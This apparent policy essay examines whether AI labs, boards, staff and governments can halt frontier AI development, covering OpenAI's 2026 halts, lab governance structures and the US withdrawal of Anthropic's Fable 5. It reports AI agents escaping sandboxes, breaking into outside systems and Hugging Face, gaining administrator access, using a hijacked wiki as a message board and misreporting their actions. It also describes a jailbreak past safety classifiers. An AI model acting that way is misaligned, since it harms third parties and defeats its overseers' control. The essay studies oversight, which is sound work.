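In August, preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical led OpenAI to tighten security and monitoring under the framework. But the response to the Hugging Face break-in began because the agents had already broken into other systems, not because the framework triggered it. The September halt also followed an escape rather than a test result. OpenAI accepts that it needs an approach that goes beyond the framework, and in August it was rewriting the framework, which Axios says mostly dates from 2023.

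OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and European law, leaves much of the same gap. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but internal use only in some cases where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

The frameworks are weakest when a rival continues development. AI News reported that the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's capacity to control them. As published, neither framework now obliges a lab to keep training paused while its competitors continue.

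Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus dated 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for progress accelerated by AI. The threshold applies whether the acceleration is observed or expected. Anthropic based its statement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR had published its own assessment of the speed-up a few days earlier.

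There is a good case for a trigger based on expectations, because by the time acceleration is obvious it may be too late to prepare. But expectations are hard for anyone outside Anthropic to check. The trigger's current effect is also unclear, because without the old pledge, meeting a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to a pause, and Amodei mainly cited other reasons for the delay he announced that month.

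### What a lab gains and loses by stopping

A halt delays a lab's research, and delays are expensive. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its August measures. It also decided to pay for the extra computing that its monitoring requires rather than charge customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Large computing commitments also make idle time expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

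The lost lead may matter even more. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", and it would erase about half the lead of a lab that is three months ahead.

Continuing to train can also harm a lab. Agents in OpenAI's tests crashed a service that its researchers relied on and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. A company that can't trust its own training systems has a commercial reason to stop and fix them, whatever it thinks about the wider risks. OpenAI has also had to tell more than 100 organisations, including some public bodies, about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue. The affected websites included government sites in the United States and Australia.

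Staff can also make it harder for a lab to continue. Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research at both labs, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Amodei believes that recruitment encourages caution. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but it is plausible because a few researchers are worth a great deal to every lab.

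Some lawmakers want the labs to slow down, but President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Most of the reasons to stop become much stronger once an incident is public. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that stopping would interrupt a test, but nobody yet understood the risk of continuing. By 21 July, the victim had been named and the press was paying attention.

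### Do the halts show that self-restraint works?

The case for self-restraint is stronger than critics tend to allow. No one is known to have ordered OpenAI to stop in July or September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". The September incident did little visible harm, as the agent mainly got a few answers out of a public chatbot. OpenAI still stopped work on all its most capable models for about a week or more. It also abandoned the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

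OpenAI had shown similar restraint before the break-in became public, when it withdrew a misbehaving model from its own staff. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though doing so hurt its own research. The AI commentator thezvi also gave the company credit in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, but thought it was a bad sign that such a step counted as good news. Two months later, thezvi wrote in *What Also Happened* that OpenAI had become much better and much faster at acting responsibly internally since July.

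The opposing view is that these halts were short and that OpenAI, the company under scrutiny, judged each one itself. It decided what counted as a fix, tested it and reported the results when it was ready. OpenAI has also been slow to disclose problems. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that after the Hugging Face incident, agents took over an obscure German wiki as a message board, and OpenAI's leadership kept this quiet for weeks. In September the research group Transluce reported evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the 19th and 20th. OpenAI had not responded when Kahn's article appeared.

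The objection also has a technical version. In thezvi's view, a lab that detects each escape, patches the gap and resumes is not dealing with the underlying problem, which is that its models will break rules to finish a task. If so, successful pauses might only postpone a failure until the models are better at avoiding detection. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

The weakest of these complaints seems to me to be that the halts were reversible, because a pause is supposed to end, and a lab that could never restart would be very reluctant to stop. The more serious problem is that the labs judge themselves. The halts give us good reason to think a lab will stop for days or weeks after an escape it can't deny, but much less reason to think it would stop long enough to lose its lead, or in response to ambiguous evidence that nobody outside has seen. Anthropic's delay comes closest to the second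 case, since no incident prompted it, but Anthropic chose its length and alone decides when it ends.

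## Can a board, a trust or the staff overrule a lab's management?

OpenAI's managers chose its halts in 2026, and Anthropic's managers chose its delay. If managers wanted to carry on despite evidence of danger, somebody else would have to give them orders or replace them. Each lab has a body that could in principle do this:

| Lab | Body above management | Strongest formal power | Known use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
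| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee | Replace the company's directors; halt a release | Two formal requests to delay a model |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect most of the directors and remove those it elected | Appointments only |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's board | Direct or replace management | No known halt |
| Meta | Meta's board | Direct or replace management | No known halt |
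| xAI | SpaceX's board | Direct or replace management | No known halt |

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object in return for commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Only the Foundation may appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand more safeguards or halt a release,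 even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

It is less clear whether the committee could halt training. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, but the strongest measure the commitments name is halting a release. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that sets out the committee's rights. The lack of a clear power to halt training is a serious gap, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being trained and tested at the time.

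The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive whatever its directors receive, so the committee should know much more about the company than any outsider does. However, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, could not establish whether anybody told the committee about the warning signs in May and June. The committee's members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation into the break-in.

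Kolter would not tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever held up a release. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had delayed other models too. He said management had not pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee affects releases, though nobody outside the company knows which models it delayed or for how long. Since management apparently didn't object, the testimony doesn't show whether the committee could prevail if it did.

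The Foundation's board also overlaps heavily with the board of the company it controls. In May 2026, all eight of the Foundation's board members except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Courthouse News Service's *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. If the Foundation dismissed the company's directors, seven of its own eight board members would lose their seats on the company's board.

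Under the agreement with the attorneys general, OpenAI had until late October 2026 to find a second director who would serve only the Foundation. It has since chosen Paul Christiano, who led its alignment research until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation says he will join the safety committee and be a non-voting observer on the company's board. His expertise should help the committee question technical claims. But the US government, where he is a senior adviser on testing AI models, will lose his help with model evaluations.

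OpenAI's own documents conflict on who makes the final decision. As of September, its Preparedness Framework still left the final decision on safeguards to management and did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. The company must also follow the OpenAI Charter, in which it promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. This promise is the closest any lab has to a rule for stopping the whole company, but *Not For Private Gain* found little sign of how OpenAI would apply it.

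### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a duty to balance profit against responsible development. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), published as the company prepared to list its shares, warned that this duty might make some investors value the shares less. The duty gives directors legal cover to stop development even when stopping is expensive, but it doesn't oblige them to stop.

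The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. Anthropic says the Trust's five trustees have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the Trust would begin with one of five board seats and gain a majority over time. It gained that majority in April 2026, according to a company announcement quoted by Kingston, a business ethics professor. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, has since become a trustee.

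Anthropic's trustees cannot order anyone to stop a training run. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with people who would give the order. Replacing directors could take weeks, which is too slow to stop an escaped agent but might be fast enough to block a release or the next large training run. The trustees have some access to evidence. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, managers had to send them the reports behind decisions about dangerous capabilities.

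The Trust is not known to have removed a director or opposed a model. Its independence is also limited, because Anthropic's 2023 design allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. If the Trust stopped the company for long, shareholders might therefore take away its power to do so again.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three labs have nothing comparable. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021. DeepMind answers to Google's management, which answers to the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, don't run Alphabet day to day, but they could overrule its managers because together they hold just over half of the shareholder votes.

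At Meta and xAI, the chief executive also has the most votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta. Musk controls SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026. xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024. A board can legally dismiss a chief executive who controls the votes, but he can then use them to replace the board. Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts and accounts and has no authority over model training.

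### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used its power over management on Friday 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive. A nonprofit already controlled the business at the time. The bylaws let a majority of directors act without warning, and four of the six did: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The outsiders held no shares in OpenAI, so the board was about as independent as any lab's has been.

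The board said publicly that day that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and had made it harder for them to do their job, but it gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). The directors did have some evidence. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Sutskever's later testimony about preparing a 52-page document. But employees had to decide whether to support the board without seeing that document.

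By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed. He testified in 2026 that he had changed sides to try to save the company from destruction, CBS News reports.

Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI, made the threat credible by promising on Sunday to hire Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that lawyers had a new subsidiary ready within 24 hours of the dismissal. Other investors were considering legal action, and one of them, Thrive Capital, led an effort to bring Altman back. Many employees also had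 money at stake, because Thrive was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

On 21 November, four days after the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI agreed to take him back. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman failed partly because it was badly prepared. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the firing for a new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the review found that the directors had acted within their powers. It also found that they had rushed, had not made a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns, and had not expected to destabilise the company. A board with a successor in place and evidence it could show the staff might have lasted longer. Warning Microsoft beforehand might also have helped, but it might have given Altman time to organise.

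The directors had the power to fire Altman, but even with better preparation they couldn't have made anyone work for his replacement. OpenAI's collapse would not have ended the work either, because most of the staff could have continued it at Microsoft. Nadella told the court that the technology would not simply have disappeared.

A board may still be able to stop a dangerous model. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, they never asked the staff to accept a delay for the sake of safety, so nobody knows how the staff would have responded. WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from worries about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. Toner, a former director, testified that the pattern of behaviour behind it included Altman's resistance to oversight, and Courthouse News Service reports that former directors had raised concerns about safety processes. These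 accounts differ slightly from WilmerHale's finding but are compatible with it, because a board that doesn't trust what the chief executive tells it cannot judge whether a model is safe, even if no particular model has alarmed it.

Delaying a model is a much smaller demand than removing a popular chief executive. Kolter's committee obtained two delays without resistance, and few people would resign over a month's delay. A year-long halt, which could ruin the company's prospects and the value of everyone's shares, would probably meet the kind of resistance the board met in 2023.

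### What the staff have asked for

The 2023 letter showed how much power staff have when nearly all of them want the same thing, but they used that power to defend their management against the board. Staff who want to slow a lab down have so far been a minority.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. According to Willison (2026), the statement had 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Sutskever and OpenAI's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

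The statement, as quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It doesn't ask any lab to stop, and the signatories don't threaten to resign. Lifland and colleagues think the government could already require American labs to slow down with very little preparation. If they are right, the government needed to decide to use the tools it already had, but the signatories asked for new ones.

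The signatories were also a small share of the workforce. Zvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the first evening:

| Lab | Signatories | Estimated staff | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The staff totals come from LinkedIn and are rough. If OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, as another estimate suggests, its share rises to nearly 8%. Either share is far below the 97% who signed in 2023. xAI was notably absent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman was himself saying in public that the industry might have to pace development, so the signatories were not defying their managers.

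Staff have more influence over a particular model when management is already inclined to listen. In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced concerns, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better at persisting with difficult tasks, but not good enough at staying within its instructions or telling users what it had done. Neither article mentions an order from the board.

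### Resignations and refusals to work

After resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, stayed but put the risk of that happening within ten years above 10%. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Days after Coxon left, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The timing suggests a link but doesn't show that the resignation prompted his call. No lab is known to have stopped a training run because somebody resigned.

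A single resignation rarely stops a project, because the lab can hire a replacement. Refusal works better when many people with scarce skills act together and ask for something specific. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

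Rival employers make a staff threat to leave more believable, as Microsoft did in 2023. But staff who quit in order to stop a kind of research achieve little if they or others can do it elsewhere. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded another lab, as Anthropic's founders had done before him.

Cooperation between the staff of different labs could reduce this problem. In February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the time. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly a thousand signatures. OpenAI still has a contract with the Pentagon, though the employees had asked for limits on military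 use rather than a complete refusal.

Employees who own shares in their lab have more to lose financially if they refuse to cooperate with management. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, describes many OpenAI and Anthropic employees as soon-to-be billionaires or worth tens of millions of dollars. Until they can sell their shares, a long halt threatens most of that wealth. In 2024 it emerged that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. The effect of owning shares may reverse once employees can sell them, because an employee with $20 million can afford to quit on principle.

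Automation may weaken staff more permanently, because a lab whose models do more of its research has less to fear from losing people.

### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some lab employees who report dangers. It covers staff responsible for handling serious safety risks. A lab may not punish or gag them if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken SB 53. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large labs must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass reports to their directors at least quarterly. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

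SB 53's special protection doesn't cover every engineer, and it doesn't cover public warnings or leaks to journalists. Most importantly, it protects people who report a danger but not people who refuse to work on it, and American employers can usually dismiss someone who turns down an assignment. Quarterly reporting is also slow. An employee who raised the alarm about OpenAI's agents on 27 June could have waited until September for the quarterly report to reach the directors, long after the break-in.

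OpenAI has had its own anonymous hotline since the review of Altman's dismissal, but staff can only report a danger that they recognise.

### Would a named owner, a supervisor and two clocks help?

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures that would give boards and staff more to work with.

The first is a named owner for every important decision, including early ones such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. Before acting, the lab would record the evidence, any objections, who made the decision and whether it could still be reversed. The public would see a summary naming the owner. Objectors' names would stay confidential so that junior employees could object without damaging their careers.

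The next measure would place an outside supervisor in each lab, with an employee's access and the power to halt a short list of actions: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. All the labs would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no lab could cut off its own supervisor's funding. Disagreements would go to a senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a deadline at each stage. The labs that have invited embedded evaluators have given them some of this access but no power to stop anything.

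Finally, labs would publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. These figures are meant to show whether a lab is starting on its next model before anyone has dealt with the problems found in the last one. The independent body, rather than the lab or the review team, would define in advance what counts as a complete review. Reviewing a generation could take as long as building it, or longer.

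For now, the paper asks only that a lab publish its decision records and both figures, which it could do next week without anyone's permission. The supervisor's powers would need a contract and eventually a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a lab facing an expensive stop might withdraw from a contract, and they would bring the stopping powers into force only once enough labs had signed.

These measures would have improved the board's position in 2023, but I doubt they would have kept Altman out. Written records would have helped settle what he had told the directors about safety. A requirement to hear objections first might have prevented the rushed decision that WilmerHale criticised. A supervisor would have given the board a source of information that didn't depend on Altman, which may be what it needed most. But dismissing a chief executive is not on the supervisor's list, and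 the two clocks would have been irrelevant because no model was in dispute. Microsoft could still have hired the staff, and a contract with OpenAI would not have bound Microsoft's new subsidiary.

The paper's proposals fit the events of June 2026 much better. On 27 June, on-call staff advised letting the test continue. Under the paper's rules, that advice would have needed a named owner and a written answer to any objection. A supervisor who didn't report to Altman could also have halted the agents for operating outside their sandbox, but would still have had to understand what the message board meant, which OpenAI's staff did not.

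## How did the US government take two models offline in one evening?

The outside supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose doesn't exist yet, but a government can already give a lab orders. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about exports, and within five hours the company had withdrawn its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all customers worldwide. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

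### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that would use it to find and fix security flaws. Fable 5 was the public version. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block apparent requests for help with hacking.

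The government knew the release was coming, according to accounts from Anthropic's side. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had given notice several times and nobody objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it.

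Researchers at Amazon, a cloud provider to Anthropic and one of its largest investors, then found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to give information useful in a cyberattack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly, and that on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

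Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and both models were offline by about 10 pm.

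The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* places the 90-minute deadline after the letter instead. The earlier time is more likely, because Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the letter, and Anthropic says the letter took effect immediately. If so, the deadline passed at 2:30 pm with no legal order behind it, and Anthropic kept the models running for almost three more hours, until it received an order backed by criminal penalties.

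### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

According to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic must get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He didn't tell the company to withdraw either model.

American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The order therefore covered a German customer in Berlin, a German engineer visiting San Francisco, and Anthropic's foreign staff, apart from those with permanent residence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, points out that customers sign up with little more than an email address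 and that anyone can disguise their location with commercial software. Even a perfect location check would not have identified foreigners living in the United States. The only safe way to comply that evening was to switch the models off for everyone.

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served Anthropic politically. That is possible, since it extended the order's effects to American customers, but it doesn't mean the company had a better option.

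### The letter and the two provisions

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, so called because a company needs a licence for a particular export once Commerce has privately informed it of the requirement. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They are fast because Commerce doesn't have to publish a draft rule, wait for comments or get other departments to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

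The letter cited two legal provisions. One is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the commerce secretary to control exports of emerging technologies essential to national security. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required", which closely fits an "is informed" letter. But the power applies to technology the government has already identified through a separate process that includes a public comment period. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler's later testimony doesn't settle whether it had, because he was comparing the letters with ordinary licence applications, which other departments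 review.

The other provision, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that fear some factual basis. But it finds no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country, as the order did.

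### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable 5 is a hosted model, so only text crosses the border when somebody abroad uses it. It is therefore unclear what Anthropic exports. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

| What might count as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty for the government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | Foreign staff who work with them | Customers never receive the weights |
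| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who obtain such answers | Most answers are harmless, so a total ban needs further justification |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

The order needed the broadest reading, and the case against that reading is strong. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce itself explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the weights or the code. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software isn't an export, and that all three were still on the department's website. In January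 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring foreign remote access under export control. This suggests that legislators thought the government lacked this power, though they sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt.

The government's best reply is that, through distillation, a foreign lab could acquire some of Fable's abilities just by using it. Most cloud software doesn't pass on its technology this way. Anthropic has often warned that foreign labs distill its models. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though skilled engineers can laboriously work backwards from it to source code. This is a good argument about what the existing rules cover, but it is less reassuring about the danger, since distilling a model may be much more practical than reverse-engineering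 object code.

The government could also argue that export rules cover the models' answers. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some model answers. To justify blocking every answer, though, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous ones. The legal question would depend on how serious the Amazon jailbreak was. The letter doesn't help this argument, because it placed the controls on the models and named no dangerous outputs.

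In a short commentary, *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless finds the government's position persuasive as a matter of caution. Loveless reasons that if officials believe a jailbreak gives foreigners access to hacking abilities, they should stop the export first and argue about the technical details later. That is a good reason for a government to have this power, but it doesn't show that Congress had granted it.

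Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible" on 15 June, but he was then relying on Anthropic's description of the order. Harvard Law Review had the letter's text and found its legal basis novel and uncertain. The order was probably easiest to defend legally for foreign staff who handle the weights, and much harder to defend for the hundreds of millions of people who only typed questions. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it might not survive a First Amendment challenge, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

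No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel it. The company dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports. It had sued 11 days into a restriction that lasted 18, so most of the restriction had passed before a judge could examine the order.

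### A grave flaw or a routine request?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and officials reluctantly imposed the controls. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that another senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

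Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday, describes a much smaller problem. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government. It understood that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall models for this reason, nearly all new releases would stop.

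In both accounts, officials asked for a withdrawal before they ordered one, and Anthropic didn't comply with the request. The accounts differ on how serious the flaw was and whether the company had a fair chance to fix it. Anthropic has the better argument about the fair chance if its timeline is right. On that timeline, it needed about two weeks to build and test a fix, so withdrawing was the only way to comply with an instruction to fix or withdraw within 90 minutes.

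The public had very little evidence to judge the flaw by. The government didn't publish the letter, and its wording became public only after news organisations obtained copies several days later. Lutnick named a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no evidence for it. According to a Semafor report that Nolan describes, officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor couldn't establish why they suspected this. Anthropic said nobody had raised the suspicion with the company.

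Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response was far out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the controls.

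Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in the report, and three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also disclosed in this later account, as it had not in its first statement, that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government could check the claim against the original report.

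Even if the claim is correct, it doesn't fully answer the government's concern. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, separates two tests a government might apply. Under an incremental-risk test, what matters is whether a model lets an adversary do something new. Under a capability-based test, what matters is only whether the model has a dangerous ability, even if others have it too. Anthropic's defence relies on incremental risk. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market fell short of Mythos's level. On that view, a small gap in Fable's safeguards might matter more than the same gap in a weaker model, because a better attacker could perhaps use it to reach abilities the weaker model lacks. Anthropic says the reported technique exposed no such abilities, and nobody has published evidence that it did.

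### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but talks were deadlocked by Tuesday 16 June. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

The government accepted less than it had wanted. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

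The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Whether that was worth it depends on which account of the flaw is right. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's own testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is reporting the centre's view accurately, that view is hard to reconcile with a flaw grave enough to justify a worldwide withdrawal, although strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

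In return, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) criticises his letter for setting no criteria for reimposing it and giving Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. The firm represented Legion in its lawsuit, but it describes the terms fairly.

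### Fast action on borrowed evidence

The government did best on speed. About a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the withdrawal, whereas OpenAI took ten days in July to shut down the models behind the Hugging Face break-in. This comparison slightly overstates the government's advantage, because switching off a public service is simpler than finding every internal copy of a model.

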